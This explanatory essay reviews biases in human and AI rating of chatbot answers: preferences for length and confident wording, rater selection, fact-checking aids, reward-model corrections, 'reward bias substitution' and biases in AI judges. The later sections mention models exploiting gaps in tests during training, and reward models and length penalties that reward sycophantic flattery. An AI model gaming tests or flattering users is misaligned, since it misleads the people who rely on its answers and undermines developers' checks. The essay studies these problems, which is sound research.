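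Only the third group provides any protection in this example, so the developer could have done as well by asking that group alone. The rule is useful mainly when nobody knows in advance which group is hardest to impress, or when different groups resist different tricks. But it also lets any group veto an answer as a matter of taste. If one group disliked a religious reply, or a secular one, the rule would reject it even if everyone else wanted it.

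### Can developers find raters who are harder to impress?

If some people do not reward length, a developer might try to find them and give their ratings more weight. PRISM has about six conversations per person, which was too few to identify these people reliably. When each person's record was split in half, the two estimates of how much that person rewards length had an average correlation of only 0.02.

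Raters may differ even when the correlation is this low. When Chen and colleagues simulated raters who differed as much as their model had estimated, histories this short produced a correlation of only 0.044 for length. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the length of a test, two estimates based on about 65 conversations each would have a correlation of 0.5, and two based on about 260 each would have a correlation of 0.8. Casual volunteers won't supply that many conversations, but professional raters could.

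Even poor estimates might help in choosing a whole panel. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the tenth of people with the lowest estimates from six conversations would have an average true weight of about 0.14 instead of 0.23. With 260 conversations each, the selected tenth would average about −0.04, which is close to no preference. These figures are optimistic because they depend on the simulated correlation being accurate and on people's habits staying the same over hundreds of conversations.

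Easier ways to predict how much a rater rewards length seem to help less. Demographic information doesn't predict it, and requests for shorter answers predict it only weakly. A one-standard-deviation increase in how often people asked for shorter answers, relative to longer ones, lowered the reward for length by only 0.78 rating points, compared with an average reward of 5.56. Chen and colleagues' software detected a request for a shorter answer from only 7% of participants.

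A developer can also easily select raters for the wrong trait. Someone who always picks the shorter answer has a low weight on length but may never notice a factual error. A panel of such people would mark down answers that are long for good reasons. A more useful measure is how often each rater catches known errors, especially in answers that sound confident.

Without known errors, the obvious substitute is to trust raters who agree with their colleagues, but this can backfire if most raters share a bias. They will agree with one another and look reliable, while someone who resists the bias will look careless. Kohli tested a standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. On one dataset, it made the AI panel less accurate (70.7%) than a simple majority vote (72.0%).

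Kohli also used the right answers to measure each judge's accuracy and weighted the judges accordingly, but this did not help much either. Across four datasets, neither this nor the first method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. A method that accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. Weighting can favour the better judges, but it can't add information that none of them has. It is unclear whether human panels, whose errors appear to be less strongly correlated, would benefit more.

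### The missing test

No published study seems to have varied the diversity of a panel and measured how many factual errors it catches in AI answers. The nearest evidence is a study, cited in *Birdwatch* (2022), in which small, politically balanced groups of crowdworkers rated the accuracy of news headlines. Their ratings predicted whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true or false.

That result is encouraging and fits the theory. Supporters of the two parties are likely to err in opposite directions on a partisan headline, so a balanced group can cancel much of the error. But party loyalty gives neither side a reason to doubt a wrong date in a confident answer about chemistry. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) likewise found that people's backgrounds affected how well they identified misinformation, but it used statements by American and Australian politicians.

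The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could plant errors in a few hundred answers, vary how sure the answers sound, and have at least 50 people in each of several countries judge all of them for the same pay and under the same time limit. They could then draw thousands of equal-sized panels from these raters, some from a single country and some mixed, and compare how many errors each kind of panel catches under each aggregation rule. The same data would show how strongly raters' errors correlate within and between countries. If the two correlations were about equal, hiring raters in more countries would improve error detection no more than hiring more raters in one.

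## Which changes to the rating process work better than adding raters?

In a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, one practised rater was slightly more accurate than a majority vote of five or six beginners. Showing raters evidence also helped, as long as it came without a verdict. Correcting the reward model afterwards is cheaper but less reliable, because training can exploit a second bias once the first is removed. AI judges are even cheaper, but they too favour confident wording. Developers can avoid most of these problems when a program can check the answer, but many questions can't be checked this way.

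### Practice and evidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The crowdworkers could search the web, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from high-quality raters.

Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about 5.5 raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. In a later round with the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, individuals reached 82.7% on their own. Some of the weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds, and raters may also have taken more care, since they completed about 13 ratings an hour in the later experiments, compared with 25 in the first. Even at the slower pace, one rating took less than 5 minutes, while 5.5 ratings at the original speed took 13, not counting the time spent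 practicing.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and was right 87.7% of the time. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the runs agreed, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the human raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

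The researchers tried nine ways of helping raters with the same difficult sentences. Showing them search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it where the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached 86% where the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Overall, this fuller help did not reliably improve accuracy.

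The combination of people and AI reached 91.3% accuracy when raters had quotations to help them. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because a later round with practised, unaided raters reached 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer made a reliable difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

The published figures imply that about 125 of the combined system's roughly 170 remaining errors were in sentences that the AI was confident about and that no person checked.

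### More time, experts and narrower questions

Extra time does not always help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom $17.50 a question to research 48 hard questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes on each question. They first saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4.

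Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so they would have done as well by accepting all its answers. Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. A second wave of participants earned a $15 bonus for most correct answers, but their accuracy was about the same. Paying for accuracy had also helped only partly in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments.

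This test was demanding because the researchers chose specialised subjects and reworded existing questions so that nobody could find the answer by searching for the question. Raters can look up a date or a quotation much more easily, which may be why web evidence helped in the DeepMind experiment.

Another change is to show raters the case for both sides. In an earlier study in the same paper, half of the 192 participants read an argument for each of two possible answers before questioning an AI model. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. A similar format in the DeepMind experiment made no reliable difference.

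Experts know more than crowdworkers, but their knowledge improves ratings only if they act on what they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the right ones. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points, but 29% of those off by two. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a right AI rating (17%) as after seeing a wrong one (21%). A developer who records only final scores could therefore miss much of what the experts noticed.

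Asking raters directly about errors can help, as the checklists in Hosking and colleagues' study did, but it also produces false alarms. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task marked individual errors in texts. When the researchers rechecked 108 of these marks, they judged only 45.3% to be correct.

An AI system can also suggest specific errors for a person to check against the source. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) used this method on 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with the original text, and found inconsistencies in 128 of them. The researchers did the checking themselves because they considered it too hard for crowdworkers, so the method may be expensive at scale. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant helped people review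 court cases against a set of requirements. The reviewers sometimes relied on it too much but still caught most of its mistakes. In both tasks, people could check what the AI told them against the documents.

### Correcting the reward model

All of these changes make ratings more expensive. A developer can instead keep the ratings and correct the reward model trained on them.

The simplest correction subtracts points for length. A more elaborate one uses regression to estimate how scores rise with length, then subtracts the trend. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared both with their own method. They used RM-Bench, a test in which the better answer is sometimes more polished and sometimes plainer. The table shows how often one 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer. The overall figure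 also includes a third group of answer pairs with intermediate difficulty.

| Correction | Better answer is more polished | Better answer is plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Editing neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression turned a preference for polished answers into a preference for plain ones and left overall accuracy unchanged. The length penalty did better, but it also lost accuracy when the better answer was the polished one.

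Shinoda and colleagues' own method finds reward-model neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the question. It then fixes those neurons at their median values to estimate what each answer would score if the two were equal in these features. The method avoided the trade-off, but it barely changed this reward model's accuracy and raised a smaller model's overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. Language models trained on the edited reward models' choices had higher win rates in three of four cases, although an AI judge decided the winners.

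Developers can also rewrite answers so that only their style changes, then test how this affects a reward model's scores. Liu, Miao and colleagues (*BIASREDUCER*, 2026) used lengthened, shortened and otherwise altered answers to identify patterns inside a reward model that represent length, confidence and other features. They then adjusted the model's last step, which turns its internal activity into a score, so that the score depended less on those patterns.

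This raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3 points on the hard pairs in RM-Bench and by 18.0 points on a set of Arena votes selected for conflicts involving style. Training the reward models further on the rewritten answers raised accuracy on the RM-Bench pairs by only 2.0 points.

The 18-point gain raised average accuracy on the Arena votes from about 33% to 51%, which is about chance. These tests also concentrate on cases where style is misleading, so almost any method that weakens the preference for style will score well on them. The regression in the table above did very well on such cases and badly on the others. Liu and colleagues guard against this by limiting how much an edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary preference data. But their method needs a list of features, so it can't target a bias that nobody has thought of.

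Even leading reward models still need repairs like these. Besides the length and hedging problems described earlier, *One Bias After Another* (March 2026) reports two biases that it describes as new, one towards answers in certain positions and one towards the writing styles of particular language models.

The paper's own correction compares a reward model's average internal activity on two kinds of answer, such as hedged and plain ones, and removes the component that separates them. This reduced the biases related to length, hedging and position. After the correction for hedging, the reward models preferred plain wording on questions they had judged correctly and hedged wording on those they had misjudged, as a developer would want. Sycophancy and the preference for particular models' styles were harder to remove, probably because neither corresponds to a single component.

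### How removing one bias can strengthen another

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues described reward bias substitution, in which a correction passes its tests but still fails in training. This happens because surface features tend to occur together, so changing the reward for one also changes what a model gains from the others.

For example, suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for the extra length of a hedge but subtracts 0.3 points because the answer sounds unsure. These effects cancel, so training neither encourages nor discourages hedging. If the developer then removes the credit for length, each hedge lowers the score by 0.3 points. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, an ideally trained model's odds of hedging would fall by a factor of $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or about 20. The length correction works as intended, but the bias towards confidence is no longer offset and now affects how the model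 writes.

Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with length penalties, described earlier, shows this kind of shift in real training. The table gives averages over four runs at each penalty strength.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Open-ended trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |
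| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Ordinary RLHF had not produced these changes, so the penalty caused them. It is less clear that the rise in confidence caused the loss of accuracy. The penalty may have lowered accuracy directly, for instance by making the model less likely to work through a question.

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed collection of answers. In the hedging example, they would find that length no longer affected the score and conclude that the correction had worked. But training changes what the model writes, and the collection may contain few answers like the new ones.

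Lamparth and colleagues proved that developers cannot predict the effect of a correction from any score calculated on the same test answers, even if they know the true quality of every answer. They constructed four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, and therefore the same score, but with a different starting model for training. In the first, the correction works without side effects. In the second, quality improves but a different bias also changes. In the third, training pressure moves to another bias and quality does not improve. In the fourth, the correction goes too far and lowers quality.

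The researchers also re-examined a published correction for length. The correction reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to many prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four leading reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them the link between length and score was stronger than before. This matters because developers often train models by comparing several answers to one prompt.

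Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend testing a correction by briefly training a model with it, or by having a model write many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The developer should then measure correctness, along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeat the test with a starting model from a different family.

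These tests take more resources than scoring a fixed collection, and they can only detect substitution among the features the developer measures. Some links between features are easy to overlook. The researchers analysed eight models' replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty could reward flattery. In their training runs, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

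### Are AI judges less biased?

An AI judge can rate far more answers than a developer could afford to have people rate. Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-Based Peer Review*, tested whether style influences such judges. (The 2025 paper called *Style Over Substance* is a different study.) They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had an AI model write a confident version and a hedged version of each. It also wrote two more versions, one with features typical of native English and one with features typical of non-native English, both without grammatical mistakes. They told the model to preserve the scientific content, and automated checks suggested that it largely had.

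Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately. The table shows the percentage of papers for which each version got the higher score. The rest were ties.

| AI reviewer | Confident / hedged | Native / non-native |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 / 8 | 17 / 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 / 6 | 19 / 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 / 27 | 33 / 32 |
| Gemma 3 | 52 / 9 | 24 / 19 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 / 10 | 19 / 17 |
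| GLM 4.7 | 55 / 19 | 37 / 34 |

All six reviewers significantly favoured confident wording, and none had a significant preference between native and non-native English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged one.

Much of this effect seems to come from a dislike of hedges. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and all six reviewers scored them below the originals. Only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. A reviewer might reasonably suspect that scientists who hedge this much doubt their own results. No human reviewers saw the rewrites, so we can't tell from this study whether people would be less affected.

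AI judges also tend to favour length more than people do. In the *PRIMEAPE* comparisons, published by Mikhailov and colleagues in November 2026, ten of twelve AI judges chose the longer answer more often than the human annotators did. On average, the judges chose it 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. The gap was 7.5 to 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu. In Hindi, where the annotators favoured longer answers especially often, the judges chose them slightly less often than the annotators did. For overall quality, the gap was close to zero when the answers had similar lengths and 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other.

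Adding more AI judges did not help. A majority vote of the five best judges agreed with the annotators slightly less than the best single judge did. In 8.9% of the judgments, all five judges agreed with each other but not with the annotator. Some of these disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes, because only one person labelled each pair before a second person reviewed the work.

Controlling one bias can also leave AI judges relying on another. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the longer summary's share of wins fell from 74% to 57% once the researchers made all summaries of an article nearly the same length. The judges then often chose by position. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, 24% to 53% of the verdicts reversed, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Allowing ties and having the judges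 consider each criterion before deciding reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

AI systems find more errors when asked to look for them. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), instructing two models to verify a manuscript rather than just review it raised the share of known errors they found from 12.1% to 22.2%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested newer models and commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93.

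The combined total counts an error as found if any one system reported it. As with human panels, acting on every report also means acting on every system's false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged 92.3% of the top-rated human reviewer's criticisms to be correct. The figure for AI reviewers was 6 to 10 percentage points lower, although they raised more significant issues. A developer could therefore use several AI systems to find possible errors and have a person check each one before it affects a rating.

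### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace human raters. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, run code against a set of tests, or check every step of a formal proof. A confident tone doesn't affect the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for being correct, false positives rose much less than under their flawed rewards.

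This approach shifts the work to writing tests and solutions, and a model can learn to exploit gaps in those too. The programs in Wen and colleagues' main experiment often passed simple tests while failing the full set. A program that checks only the final number will accept a correct answer reached by a lucky guess or an invalid derivation. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the original problem.

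Many requests have no such test. No program can settle whether a letter of condolence is tactful or how much attention a summary should give to each side of a dispute. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people prefer. Long factual answers can be partly tested. A developer can check each sentence against a source, but this won't reveal whether the answer has left out something important.

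When a task has both a checkable part and a matter of taste, adding the two scores can let style outweigh correctness. If a correct answer earns 1 point and style can earn up to 1.5, a polished wrong answer can beat a plain right one. The developer can prevent this by counting style only for answers that pass the check. Raters' preferences for length and confidence would still influence how the model writes, but they couldn't outweigh an error that the check detects.

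### Why a different method can catch what different people miss

Raters from different countries read the same confident answer, so they may all accept the same false date. A rater who looks up the date can still make a mistake, for instance by trusting an unreliable website, but is much less likely to be misled by the answer's tone.

Suppose one rater catches 10% of the errors in confident answers. A second rater also catches 10%, but half of those are errors the first rater caught, so together they catch 15%. Replacing the second rater with a check that caught 10% independently of the first would raise the total to 19%. Replacing the second rater with a search that independently caught 60% would raise it to 64%. Most of the gain from using the search comes from its greater accuracy, and some comes from its errors having different causes.

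*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) measured how much people's and AI models' errors overlap when they try to detect synthetic legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation in which images they got right was 0.66 to 0.84 between two AI models, but 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. People and AI judges may share more errors when they rate written answers, since both respond to confident wording. An AI system that opens the cited source or runs the code should therefore add more than one that only reads the answer.

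The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, which left nothing in the text for a reader to notice. A reader from another country would see the same incomplete paper, but someone who compared it with a list of what such a paper should report might notice what was missing.
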